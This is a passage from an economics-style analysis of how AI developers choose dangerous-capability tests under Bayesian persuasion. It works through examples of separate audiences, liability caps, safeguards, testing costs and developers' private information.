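If the regulator and investors share their test results, then at 14% the regulator refuses release and investors refuse to pay, so the developer gets nothing from the 467 models. It still earns 0.70 altogether from 200 harmless releases and 333 premiums for models that both tests flagged, but this is half of what a single public test would have earned it. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) recommends the public model when receivers may share what they were told, and adds that this happens often in practice. *Algorithmic Opacity as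 a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) makes a similar point about the disclosure of automated decision systems.

Information meant for one audience reaches others unless something practical keeps them apart, and the same person may belong to several audiences at once.

Investors who wait for the regulator's release decision also learn what her test found, because she allows general release only if she thinks danger is at most 10% likely. Separate tests therefore help the developer only if investors commit their money before she decides. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, study a firm whose financing contract is visible both to the capital market and to a second party, such as a competitor, whose reaction affects the firm's profits. Competitors who see a public flag learn that the capability is within reach, so the developer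 gains only the premium that remains after they respond.

However, there are good reasons to give some audiences more detail than others. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing broad findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies, partly because full publication could help people misuse a model. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) models arrangements between fully public and fully private disclosure by letting each channel reach any chosen group of receivers, and examines when one arrangement is better for the sender than another.

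A regulator might see everything that investors see, plus a confidential annex. Model B's developer publishes the generous test, which flags 800 models in 1,000, and uses the annex to show the regulator which of those she can still approve for release. Half of the 800 are harmless, so she can approve 444, including 44 dangerous ones, without exceeding her threshold. The developer gets 1.84, almost as much as with two entirely separate tests. If investors wait for the regulator's decision, the developer gets only 1.18 and is better off without the annex. Tiered disclosure helps a developer that wants to frighten the market and reassure the regulator only if investors pay before they see her decision.

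### Public claims and committee votes

Developers also make claims that no test supports. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, analyse free and unverifiable claims made to two audiences. One of their examples is a firm that always wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. In private, neither the bond-raters nor the union would believe its claims about its profits, since it would tell the bond-raters that it is rich and the union that it is poor. In public, a lie that helped it with one audience would hurt it with the other, so its claims may be credible, an effect they call mutual discipline.

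An AI developer is tempted to tell the regulator that its model is harmless and investors that it is dangerous. Suppose it must instead make one public claim to both, where release is worth 1 and a reputation for having a dangerous model is worth a. A developer with a dangerous model will admit it only if a is at least 1, and one with a harmless model will say so only if a is at most 1, so both are honest only if a is exactly 1. Public claims can be credible more generally if the developer's payoff also depends on whether the model is actually dangerous. For example, investors might pay 1.5 for a dangerous model but take back 1 if it turns out to be harmless. A false claim of danger is then worth 0.5, less than the 1 from release, so the developer does better by being honest in both cases.

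A second audience can also undermine communication that would be honest in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A developer that would be frank with a regulator in private might exaggerate if investors were also listening, much as someone writing a reference may be less honest if the candidate will read it.

Members of a committee that votes on a release decide together, unlike audiences that each act on their own. *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers* (Wang, 2015) compares showing every member the same result with giving each member a separate, independently drawn one. The sender, here the developer, does at least as well with the shared result. With separate results, a member knows that her vote matters only when the others are split, so she considers what they must have seen to split that way. Under some conditions the members are better off with separate results,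 so the developer and the committee may disagree about which to use.

When all members see the same test result, the developer needs to persuade only as many of them as the voting rule requires. Suppose five members would allow release if they thought the probability that the model is dangerous was at most 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, respectively. Under majority rule the third most lenient member decides, and Model B's developer needs a detection rate of 83.3%, as before. Under unanimity the strictest member decides, and the required rate rises to 96.9%, even though no member's view of the risk has changed.

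The theory is hardest to apply when receivers care about what the others do and may hear different things. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their method fails there, because a person's action may depend on how well informed she thinks the others are. Bank runs are partly like this. In *Persuading Multiple Audiences*, Inostroza (2020) studies a policy maker who tests a bank while several types of market participant watch. The best assessment is opaque when the bank's assets are good and transparent when they are poor. In a later version of the paper, Inostroza finds that transparency should rise as bad loans increase and as the bank's liquidity buffers shrink. A developer without a premium similarly tests little when its model is presumed safe and a lot when it is presumed dangerous, although the tester in Inostroza's model is a policy maker trying to prevent a default.

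## Liability, safeguards and the cost of testing

The analysis so far has assumed that the developer loses nothing when a model it released turns out to be dangerous. Suppose now that it loses L in that case, through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Release is still worth 1 to the developer, so its expected payoff at a posterior of q is 1 − Lq up to the release threshold and 0 above it.

### The liability switch

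A harmless release is worth 1 to the developer and a dangerous one is worth 1 − L. If L is below 1, a dangerous release is still profitable, so Model B's developer wants as many dangerous models to pass as the decision-maker will tolerate. That developer still prefers the test with 83.3% detection and no false alarms, and Model A's developer remains indifferent among the tests that cannot block release. If L is above 1, a dangerous release is a loss, and both developers want a test that stops every dangerous model.

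The concave closure confirms this. The payoff curve starts at 1 when the model is certainly harmless, slopes down to 1 − Lt at the threshold and is 0 when danger is certain. The straight line joining its two ends has height 1 − t at the threshold. If L is below 1, the corner of the curve lies above that line, so the developer can still gain from a test that sometimes leaves the probability of danger at the threshold. If L is above 1, the whole curve lies on or below the line, so the developer does best with a perfect test at every prior.

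| Developer's average payoff | Model A, no test | Model A, perfect test | Model B, 83.3% detection | Model B, perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| L = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| L = 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| L = 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The switch comes when the developer would itself refuse to release a model it knew to be dangerous. Model A's developer previously had nothing to gain by sharing even proof of danger. With L above 1, it would want that proof revealed, because the proof would stop a release it would regret.

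As L passes 1, the decision-maker's average payoff jumps from 0.60 to 0.96 for Model A and from 0 to 0.60 for Model B. Her payoff doesn't change when L rises from 0 to 0.9 or from 2 to 10. If release is worth as much to the developer as to the public, the developer has to bear just over a tenth of the harm of 10 for this jump to occur. If release is worth only a fifth as much to the developer as to the public, a fiftieth of the harm is enough.

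A flat fee for each release doesn't change the developer's ranking of tests, as long as release remains profitable. A loss that a dangerous model causes whether or not the developer releases it, for example because someone steals it, doesn't change the ranking either. This loss is proportional to the believed probability of danger, so its average is the same under every test, as with the proportional premium. Only a loss that depends on both danger and release moves the developer towards a stronger test.

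The switch at L = 1 also assumes that the developer can use a perfect test. If Model A's developer can choose only between no test and the test with 80% detection and 20% false alarms, then at L = 2 it gets 0.92 without the test and 0.76 with it. The developer loses far more from releases blocked by false alarms than it saves in liability. It prefers the test only if L is above 7.

### When closer interests reduce testing

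Liability gives the developer some of the decision-maker's concerns, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that closer interests do not always lead to better information. They define interests as more aligned if, at every belief, the sender likes the receiver's choice at least as much as before, compared with any other action. When the receiver's preferences move towards the sender's in this way, the sender always does at least as well as before, though he may provide more information or less. Evidence is more valuable to him when the receiver responds to it as he would like, but she also needs less of it before she does what he wants.

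Bringing the developer's and decision-maker's interests closer together can weaken or improve the test, depending on whose interests change. If the decision-maker becomes more like the developer and raises her threshold from 10% to 20%, Model B's developer needs only a weaker test. If the developer becomes more like the decision-maker, the test generally improves. Curello and Sinander prove that adding a fixed share of the decision-maker's payoff to the developer's always makes the developer's curve coarsely more convex. When the fact has two possible values, the developer then chooses a test at least as informative as before. The result holds because a decision-maker can always use information, so her payoff is convex in her belief. In the running example, Model B's developer switches to a perfect test once it puts a weight of more than one-ninth on the decision-maker's payoff.

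Their proof requires the developer's concern for the decision-maker's payoff to be proportional, or at least convex. Concern that tapers off as the decision-maker does better can have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer's payoff includes a tenth of the square root of the decision-maker's. Model A's developer then gets 1.08 without a test and 1.06 with a perfect one. Any test result that worries the decision-maker lowers the developer's payoff more than an equally reassuring result raises it, so the developer now avoids small, harmless tests it was previously indifferent about. Curello and Sinander note that concave concern is natural, since it captures a dislike of inequality. A company that dreads a bad headline more than it enjoys a good one may have a similar concern.

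### Liability that a company cannot pay

The average loss L is the chance that someone uses a dangerous model to do harm, multiplied by what the developer would then pay. If release is worth $500 million and that chance is 1%, L exceeds 1 only if the developer would pay more than $50 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes an extreme "judgment-proof problem", in which few if any parties could be held to account after a large enough catastrophe.

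A cap on damages can prevent the switch. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models limited liability by assuming that a developer never pays more in a period than it earned from sales in that period. If release is worth at least that revenue to the developer, L cannot exceed 1, however large the harm. That limit may fit a start-up with one model, but a company with other profitable products has more to lose.

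The accuracy of the test affects how much a cap matters. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) describes an agent who runs noisy experiments and shares in the results of whatever he launches. The cap limits his losses from very harmful launches, but with noiseless experiments he would launch nothing harmful, and the cap would never apply. An AI developer first chooses how accurate a test it wants, and the cap affects that choice too.

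Contracts can move the loss elsewhere too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026), frontier developers use business contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. The institute is campaigning for a strict-liability law, so this is an advocate's account, but developers have a clear incentive to do this. Even liability that stays with the developer may do little to improve safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports mixed evidence from other industries, where more liability sometimes had little or no effect on product safety.

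In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), extra liability gives a model's provider more reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which limits what they can invest. Investment rises if safety work can remove most of the new liability cost, so it may not rise for a developer with no good test available.

In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) counts these suits among the first tests of the companies' liability. These harms have little to do with whether a model can help build a weapon. In the simple model, liability for them resembles a flat fee on release and does not change the choice of a dangerous-capability test. Chen and Hua, in *The Economic Journal*, reach a compatible conclusion by a different route. They find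 that making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can raise welfare, but that liability cannot bring about fully efficient research aimed at extreme risks, and that regulating those risks directly can do better.

One way around the cap is to charge developers before release. Trout proposes that the government indemnify AI developers in return for a compulsory fee based on the risk, as estimated by surveyed experts. If the fee is 2 times the posterior, the developer's payoff at release is 1 − 2q, the same as with an L of 2. For a release worth $500 million, the developer of an untested Model A would pay $40 million up front. If a dangerous model had a 1% chance of causing harm, a court would have to collect $100 billion afterwards to create the same incentive through damages. The scheme depends on the experts' estimate changing when the developer runs a better test,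 because a fee that was the same for every developer would not affect the choice of test.

A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would hold frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay. This would help compensate victims, but a company that has exhausted its own assets loses nothing more when its rivals pay the rest. Its L would rise only if the rivals, knowing they might have to pay, found a way to press it to test.

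Liability could fall on an outside auditor instead. Youmbi Fotso and colleagues show that when payments are unrestricted, a principal who hires an intermediary chooses the obtainable test that maximises their joint surplus. The auditor's expected loss from dangerous releases would then affect the choice of test as much as the developer's own, provided that the developer could obtain the stronger test under some payment scheme. But auditors are generally smaller than the companies they audit, so they are probably even less able to pay damages.

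### Release with safeguards

Release is rarely all or nothing. Let the decision-maker allow a model above the threshold to go out with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and let these cost the developer c in lost sales and extra work. Model B's developer can now release without any test and get 1 − c. The payoff curve is 1 up to the threshold and 1 − c above it, and the closure falls in a straight line between them. The best test is the same as before, but it is worth much less:

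gain from the best test = c(1 − p)/(1 − t)

The test clears two-thirds of models like B for unrestricted release, and the developer saves the cost of safeguards on each. At c = 0.1 the gain is 0.067, compared with 0.67 when a model that failed could not be released. For a release worth $500 million, a gain of 0.067 is about $33 million. If a test strong enough to rule out danger costs more than this, the developer skips it and adopts the safeguards. A company can present this choice as a precaution, as OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes done.

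The gain shrinks as the prior probability of danger rises, because fewer models pass. It is 0.089 at a prior of 20% and 0.011 at 90%, although the test has to be far stronger at 90%. So safeguards discourage testing most for the models that seem most dangerous.

A decision-maker who can demand safeguards should not keep her threshold at 10%, which came from comparing release with refusal. Suppose safeguards prevent 95% of the harm and reduce her benefits by 0.1. Safeguarded release is then worth 0.9 − 0.5q to her and unrestricted release 1 − 10q, so she should allow unrestricted release only when q is below about 1%. Model A, at 4%, no longer qualifies for unrestricted release, so its developer must add safeguards or show that the model doesn't need them. A good enough test is worth 0.097 to Model A's developer and 0.061 to Model B's. Although Model A met the 10% threshold, its developer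 now has more reason to test, because Model A is more likely to pass and the test it needs can have a lower detection rate.

These results assume that the safeguards work. If they prevent only 80% of the harm, safeguarded release is worth 0.9 − 2q to the decision-maker, and she refuses it when q is above 45%. Model B can still be released with safeguards if it is untested, because its q is 40%, but not if it has failed a conclusive test. Model B's developer gets 0.90 without a test and 0.60 with a perfect one. No test could add more than 0.011, and the test that did so would have to be loose enough that a flag never raised q above 45%. The developer of a model presumed dangerous is therefore in the same position as Model A's developer at the outset, and does better without a conclusive test. The decision-maker would get 0.60 with a perfect test but gets only 0.10 without one.

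Mistakes about safeguards also lead to large losses. If she believes that they prevent 95% of the harm but they prevent only 80%, an untested Model B is worth 0.10 to her instead of the 0.70 she expects, and a model known to be dangerous is worth −1.1. Testing the safeguards could reveal the mistake, but the developer chooses that test too. If she already trusts the safeguards enough to allow release, the developer has no more reason to attack them hard than Model A's developer had to look hard for dangerous capabilities.

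A limited release can restrict an AI model's use and test the model at the same time. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer may sell to a sample of users in the first period, learn about the risks, and then release widely or withdraw. They cite as an example Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026. Their developer restricts the first release only if its own share of the expected harm exceeds its earnings from selling to everyone, because a full release would also reveal the risks. In Model A's terms, 0.04 × L would have to exceed 1, which requires an L above 25, whereas a free laboratory test needed only an L above 1.

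Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) conclude that the regulator should set the size of the trial herself and approve wider release only after seeing the results. This works in their model even when liability is limited. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) had found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval would be enough, but that mandatory testing combined with liability would come close to the best outcome if tests were cheap. The change in their conclusion is a reason not to rely too heavily on either result. The 2026 policy also needs a regulator who can judge how risky the AI model is before the trial, and who can still undo a release if the trial goes badly. That is possible while the company hosts the AI model, but not once people have downloaded it.

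### When tests cost money

The basic theory treats tests as free. If they are not, the developer's payoff at a given belief depends on whether a cheap or an expensive test led to it, so the concave closure cannot be drawn. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, find a family of costs that avoids this problem. They start from a measure of uncertainty, which can be any concave function of the belief. Examples are entropy, the standard measure in information theory, and q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 50% and zero when q is 0% or 100%. A test then costs k times the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty.

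A cost of this kind can be divided among the possible test results. The developer can subtract from the payoff at each posterior a cost based on how certain that posterior is, then take the closure of the new curve as before. Gentzkow and Kamenica measure the fall in uncertainty from a fixed reference belief instead of the prior, because the cost of a drug trial doesn't depend on what people thought of the drug beforehand.

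They return to their prosecutor, using entropy to measure uncertainty. When k is 0, he wins convictions 60% of the time, as before. When k is 2, proving innocence is too expensive, so a result in the defendant's favour still leaves the judge thinking guilt is 15% likely. The prosecutor now incriminates 72% of the guilty and 31% of the innocent, and wins convictions 43% of the time. When k is 10, he doesn't investigate. The judge is equally well off in all three cases.

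Model A's developer was indifferent among the tests that could not block release, so any positive testing cost makes it strictly prefer not testing to all of them. A developer required by law to test will look for the cheapest test that complies. Cost also raises the level of liability at which the developer switches to wanting a perfect test. If that test costs C, the developer wants it only when L is above 1 + C/p. At C = 0.05, that threshold is 2.25 for Model A and 6 for a model with a 1% prior probability of being dangerous. Liability therefore affects testing least for the models least likely to be dangerous, for which a strong test is also worth least to the decision-maker.

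Model B's developer has a real use for its test and gives it up gradually. Take q(1 − q) as the measure, with Model B's 40% as the reference belief. A pass must still bring the belief down to 10%, or it is useless, so the developer economises on the flag. The best flag leaves the belief at 10% + 1/√k, or at 100% if k is below about 1.2:

| Cost parameter k | Belief after a flag | Chance of release | Cost of the test | Developer's net payoff |
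|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 100% | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 11.1 or more | no test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 4 the test detects 90% of dangerous models but also flags 40% of harmless ones. The developer saves money by not finding out whether a flagged model is dangerous, and the public loses some harmless models. When k is above 11.1, the developer doesn't test Model B, and the model isn't released. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that this can also happen when testing has a fixed cost.

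If the developer can release Model B with safeguards at c = 0.1, it stops testing once k reaches about 1.1, a tenth of the earlier figure.

Higher testing costs do not always reduce what the receiver learns about the things that matter to her. Gentzkow and Kamenica construct an example with two facts in which a higher cost leads the sender to reveal something he would otherwise have withheld, and the receiver benefits. However, they also prove that raising k never makes a uniquely best test strictly more informative.

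### Cyber tests and biology tests

Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that their assumption excludes some reasonable costs, such as a cost equal to the sum of a test's two accuracy rates. The costs of real capability tests may not follow one formula either. A cyber evaluation and a laboratory trial produce evidence so differently that using a single k for both is hard to justify.

A flag from a realistic cyber test is conclusive and easy to check, so the expense is in making a pass convincing. It is therefore more natural to let the cost of such a test rise with S, the total sensitivity, which determines the miss rate. If each unit of S costs κ, Model B's developer needs about 1.8 units at a threshold of 10%, and the test is worth running if κ is below 0.37. At a threshold of 1%, the developer needs 4.2 units, and κ must be below 0.14. If safeguards are available at c = 0.1, both limits on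 κ fall by a factor of ten. Because flags are still conclusive when the test is expensive, the developer either pays for a convincing pass or doesn't test, and the false alarms in the table above don't arise.

In biology, both results are noisy. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to show whether the models helped, and halving the width of its range of estimates would take roughly four times as many participants. Extra attempts at a cyber task run mostly on computers, although expert elicitation is not cheap.

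Safeguards, by contrast, probably cost developers less in biology than in cyber. Few customers need help with dangerous pathogens, so refusing that help loses few sales. Security teams want much the same skills that attackers do, so restrictions in cyber lose more. If safeguards do cost less in biology and strong tests cost more there, a developer should be more willing to skip the strong test and adopt safeguards in biology, and more willing to run a strong test in cyber.

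Good and bad results from the same test may also cost different amounts to produce. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, studies a sender who has some private evidence and then runs a public test that gathers more evidence piece by piece. In a drug trial, bad news may cost more because the company must treat patients who don't recover. If good news is not too expensive relative to bad news, a sender with encouraging private evidence runs a stronger test than it otherwise would, to set itself apart from less confident senders. The receiver then learns from the choice of test as well as its result. If good news is much more expensive than bad news, the most confident sender expects to pay the most. Senders with different private evidence may then choose the same test, and the receiver can learn less than if the sender had no private evidence.

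Elicitation seems closer to the second case. Evaluators can stop at the first successful attack, but they have to spend the whole budget on a model that keeps failing. A developer with good private reasons to think its model is harmless would therefore expect to pay the most for a cyber test. For this reason, a decision-maker should be cautious about treating a modest test as a sign that the developer has something to hide.

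## When the developer and its audience hold different beliefs

In the models so far, the developer and the decision-maker have the same prior. But a developer has watched its AI system through training, and even people who have seen the same evidence disagree about what such systems can do. Sometimes both sides know they disagree and neither changes its mind. At other times the developer knows something the decision-maker doesn't, and she can try to infer it from the developer's choice of test.

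### Open disagreement

In Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (2016), the sender and receiver start from different priors. Each knows the other's prior but keeps their own. They agree on the test's error rates, so any result multiplies both parties' odds by the same factor.

Suppose the decision-maker thinks Model B has a 40% chance of being dangerous and its developer thinks the chance is 4%. If the model passes the test with 83.3% detection and no false alarms, each of them should cut their odds of danger to a sixth. Her belief drops to 10% and the developer's to 0.7%, so her odds are 16 times the developer's both before and after the test.

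Release depends only on the audience's posterior, so dangerous models may still pass at most a sixth as often as harmless ones. Within that limit, the developer wants both kinds to pass as often as possible, however likely it thinks each kind is, so it chooses the same test as before. The formula for the required detection rate therefore still holds, with the audience's prior as p.

Alonso and Câmara show that a sender whose prior differs from the receiver's behaves like one who shares the receiver's prior but values the outcomes differently. The equivalent payoff in each case is the sender's actual payoff multiplied by the sender's prior for that case and divided by the receiver's. Model B's developer therefore acts as if a harmless release were worth 0.96/0.60 = 1.6 and a dangerous one 0.04/0.40 = 0.1. Both values are positive, so the developer still wants as many releases of each kind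 as the receiver will allow.

The developer's own prior determines how much it expects to gain from the test. A developer that thinks its model is 4% likely to be dangerous expects the test to lead to release 96.7% of the time. A developer that thinks its model is 70% likely to be dangerous would run the same test but expect release only 41.7% of the time. If the test cost half the value of release, the first developer would pay for it and the second would not.

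A developer that is more confident its model is safe is also more willing to choose a stronger test. When the developer didn't know whether the threshold was 10% or 1%, and both sides put the danger at 40%, it aimed for the stricter threshold only if it thought that threshold had more than about a 9% chance of being the real one. If the developer instead puts the danger at 4% while its audience stays at 40%, a chance above 0.6% is enough, because the developer expects the stronger test to catch almost nothing more than the weaker one.

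If a test must have the same error rate for dangerous and safe models, the audience's prior sets the minimum accuracy, and the developer's prior determines whether it wants more. When the audience puts the probability of danger at 70%, a pass leads to release only if the test is at least 95.5% accurate. A developer that shares this prior chooses that minimum. A developer that puts the probability at 20% prefers a perfect test, because it then expects release 80% of the time, compared with 77% at the minimum accuracy.

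Disagreement is worst for the public when the developer is more worried than the decision-maker. Suppose the decision-maker thinks Model A has a 4% chance of being dangerous and its developer thinks the chance is 40%. She will release it untested, while the developer expects a perfect test to block release 40% of the time. The more worried the developer is, the more it expects to lose from a strong test. The decision-maker expects an untested release to be worth 0.60 to her, but if the developer is right, it is worth −3 on average.

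### Disagreement and the capability premium

When the developer and the market shared a prior, a premium proportional to the market's belief had no effect on the choice of test, because both expected the market's posterior to equal that prior on average. A developer with a different prior can expect a different average. Suppose the market assigns a 4% probability to the dangerous capability and the developer assigns 40%. The market expects a perfect test to leave its belief at 4% on average. The developer expects the test to prove the capability 40% of the time, so it expects the market's belief to average 40% after the test.

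With a premium of 5 times the belief, the developer expects a perfect test to increase the premium from 0.2 to 2. If the regulator also starts at 4%, the test reduces the developer's expected gain from release from 1 to 0.6, so its total rises from 1.2 to 2.6. The developer now wants a strong test of a model that everyone else presumes safe. Even with a small premium, it is no longer indifferent. If the premium is below about 1.2 times the belief, the developer wants the test that catches every dangerous model and flags 37.5% of the harmless ones, so that a flag leaves the regulator exactly at her threshold. Above that, it wants a perfect test.

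A developer whose model has an inflated reputation wants the reverse. Suppose the regulator and the market think there is a 40% chance that Model B is dangerous, while the developer thinks the chance is 4%. The developer would expect a perfect test to lead to release 96% of the time but to cut the expected premium from 2 to 0.2, for a total payoff of 1.16, compared with 2 for no test. The developer's best choice is a loose test that flags 92% of dangerous models and 52% of harmless ones. The market's estimate is then 54% after a flag and 10% after a pass, and the developer's expected payoff is 2.15.

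Alonso and Câmara call a receiver a sceptic if the sender would gain from the receiver sharing the sender's view, and a believer otherwise. When the fact being tested has two possible values and the sender's payoff is proportional to the receiver's estimate of it, the sender wants a perfect test for a sceptic and no test for a believer. With three or more possible values, the sender can almost always find a test that helps him, even with a believer.

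In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician thinks these have probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and the bureaucrat thinks 10%, 40% and 50%. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects, which is 1.7 before any test. The politician expects a benefit of only 1.1. She does best with a test that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. When it isn't, the bureaucrat concludes that it is probably 2 and raises his effort to 1.83. The politician sees a 90% chance of this, mostly because she thinks the benefit is probably 1, and she expects an average effort of 1.8.

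An AI developer with overoptimistic investors could do something similar. It could commission a test that accurately shows whether a model has middling cyber ability but doesn't distinguish a weak model from an exceptional one. If the test showed that the model wasn't middling, investors who already thought it was either middling or exceptional would conclude that it was exceptional.

Open disagreement is a slightly odd assumption. Alonso and Câmara justify it partly by the lack of experiments or historical records that would bring people to a common view, which is a fair description of dangerous capabilities. But a decision-maker who thinks there is a 4% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and hears that its developer puts the chance at 40%, ought to ask what the developer has seen. Alonso and Câmara note that if a receiver does not realise that the sender has private information,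 the sender chooses a test as if the two openly disagreed.

### When the developer knows more

Now suppose the decision-maker does realise it. Half of all developers privately know that their model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and half know that theirs has a 30% chance. The decision-maker knows these proportions but can't tell the confident developers from the worried ones. Her threshold is 10%, and she can see how strong each developer's test is.

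If every developer chooses the same test, she learns nothing from the choice, so her prior is the average, 16%. The required detection rate is then 41.7%.

A confident developer would like to prove that it believes the risk is low, because a model known to have a 2% risk needs no test. It can't simply say so, since a worried developer would say the same, but it could choose a test that a worried developer wouldn't want to copy. A worried developer that admitted its 30% risk would need a test with a 74.1% detection rate, and would be able to release 77.8% of the time. Copying a weaker test would give it a better chance of release, so the confident developer has to choose a detection rate of 74.1% or slightly above.

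But at 74.1%, a pass wins release even if the decision-maker thinks that the developer is a worried one. The confident developer has gone to the trouble of proving its confidence and gained nothing from it. It does better if everyone tests at 42%:

| | Confident developer's chance of release | Worried developer's chance of release | Decision-maker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows each developer's risk | 100% | 77.8% | 0.40 |
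| Everyone tests at 42% | 99.2% | 87.5% | 0 |
| Everyone tests at 74% | 98.5% | 77.8% | 0.47 |

There are other equilibria, in which developers all choose the same detection rate. It can be any rate between 42% and 74%, as long as the decision-maker assumes that any developer who chooses a weaker test is worried. It can't be above 74%, because any developer could then drop to 74% and still get its model released if it passed, whatever the decision-maker believed about the developer.

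*Interim Bayesian Persuasion* (Perez-Richet, 2013) helps predict which of these to expect. It studies a sender who knows for certain whether he deserves approval and then chooses a test. Every equilibrium outcome is one that could arise with both kinds of sender choosing the same test. Three different rules for interpreting an unexpected choice all select the outcome that is best for the deserving sender. Under one of these rules, a receiver who sees an unexpected test should ask who would gain if everyone switched to the equilibrium in which senders use it. In the example, both confident and worried developers would gain from a move to 42%, so the receiver should infer nothing from the move and approve.

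Other reasoning is also sensible. If everyone else tests at 74%, a worried developer stands to gain almost 10 percentage points by testing at 42%, while a confident one stands to gain less than 1. A decision-maker who sees a 42% test might well conclude that the developer is probably worried. If developers expect her to think so, they keep testing at 74%, and she is much better off. I don't think theory settles which interpretation is right, and custom may matter more.

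The prediction is more precise when developers know for certain whether their models are harmless. Perez-Richet shows that if a perfect test is available, a deserving sender always wins approval, since he would otherwise switch to the perfect test. For Model B, this leaves tests with no false alarms and a detection rate from 83.3% to 100%. If senders also care slightly about how highly the receiver thinks of them after approval, only the perfect test remains. A developer that is certain its model is harmless loses nothing by choosing a stronger test.

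### A strong test as a signal of confidence

In the 2% and 30% example, a strong test didn't work as a signal because passing led to the same release however strong the test was. Suppose instead that insurers or cautious customers add 0.05 to the value of a released model if they think it is at most 1% likely to be dangerous. A confident developer can now set itself apart by using a test with an 86.4% detection rate, which gives it an expected payoff of 1.03, more than it gets when everyone tests at 42%. A worried developer that copied this test would pass 74.1% of the time and expect 0.778, no more than it gets by admitting its risk and using a test with a 74.1% detection rate. It therefore uses the weaker test, and the developer with the safer model runs the stronger one.

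*Bayesian signaling* (Hedlund 2014) gives the general argument for a sender whose payoff rises continuously as the receiver's belief improves. A sender with good private news expects to do well on a precise test, so he loses less than others by taking one. If he chooses a test so precise that only a sender with good news would gain from it, the receiver should therefore infer that his news is good. Hedlund finds that in every equilibrium where the receiver reasons this way, either the choice of test reveals the sender's news or the test itself reveals the truth. The sender with bad news runs the test he would have run if the receiver had known his news, while the sender with good news usually has to run one he would not otherwise choose.

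Suppose a developer needs no permission to release its model, and its sales are 1 − q², where q is the probability customers assign to the model being dangerous. If customers knew the developer's private estimate of that risk, it would not test, whether the estimate was 2% or 30%. If they don't know, a 30% developer still doesn't test and sells 0.91, while a 2% developer runs a test with about 30% detection and no false alarms. The 2% developer expects this test to flag its model only 0.6% of the time. A 30% developer would expect a flag 9% of the time, which is enough to deter it from copying the test, so customers can tell the two apart by whether they test.

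In Hedlund (2017), *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*, when a perfect test is not the sender's first choice, his private knowledge makes the tests strictly more informative than they would be if both sides knew the same things. This helps the receiver and hurts the sender. Hedlund's earlier paper points out that, as a result, a sender may want to show his private evidence to a receiver who would rather not see it. In the release example, a decision-maker who can rely on every developer testing at 74% gets a payoff of 0.47, compared with 0.40 if the developers could prove their risks to her. But if they all test at 42%, she is better off seeing the evidence.

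A developer can also benefit from knowing less. Alonso and Câmara (2017), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, prove that a sender who could run a perfect test never gains on average from getting private information before choosing a test. In the sales example, if a developer doesn't know its own risk, customers put the risk at 16% and the developer sells 0.974 without a test, while developers that know their risk sell 0.952 on average. Alonso and Câmara suggest that a prosecutor might avoid meeting a witness so that the judge knows the prosecutor hasn't asked exploratory questions. An AI developer could commit to a test before training finishes, but it would have trouble proving that it hadn't looked at the model since.

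Private knowledge can help a sender when no perfect test exists. In another of their examples, a prosecutor can investigate banks in only one of two countries, and the judge convicts only on proof. The prosecutor has a 25% chance of a conviction if she doesn't know which country holds the defendant's account, and a 50% chance if she does. A developer that wants to prove its model is powerful, but can run only one deep test, is in the same position and could use its own early results to choose between testing cyber and biology. A developer that wants a clean result could use the same knowledge to test the area where it expects the model to be weaker. The decision-maker should probably consider who chose a test's subject as well as how strong the test was.

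The prediction also depends on how the available tests differ. *The optimal choice of pre-launch reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2012) models a firm that chooses how tough a public test of its new product will be, with the tester's expertise held fixed. Passing a tougher test impresses buyers more, and failing it hurts less. The firm always picks either the toughest test available or the softest. The toughest is best when buyers start with a low opinion of the product and have little information of their own, which is roughly the position of Model B's developer.

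Perez-Richet finds a similar jump when tests vary in precision and the receiver would approve by default. Suppose 4% of developers know that their models are dangerous, the rest know that theirs are harmless, and every test has equal error rates. If the rule requires at least 70% accuracy, a flag from a 70% test isn't enough to block release, so every developer is content with that test. If the rule requires 75%, a flag raises the receiver's belief that the model is dangerous to 11%, which does block release. Developers with harmless models then want the most accurate test available, and those with dangerous models have to choose it too or reveal that their models are dangerous. A small change in the minimum standard can therefore move everyone from a weak test to the strongest one, or back again.

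### What silence reveals

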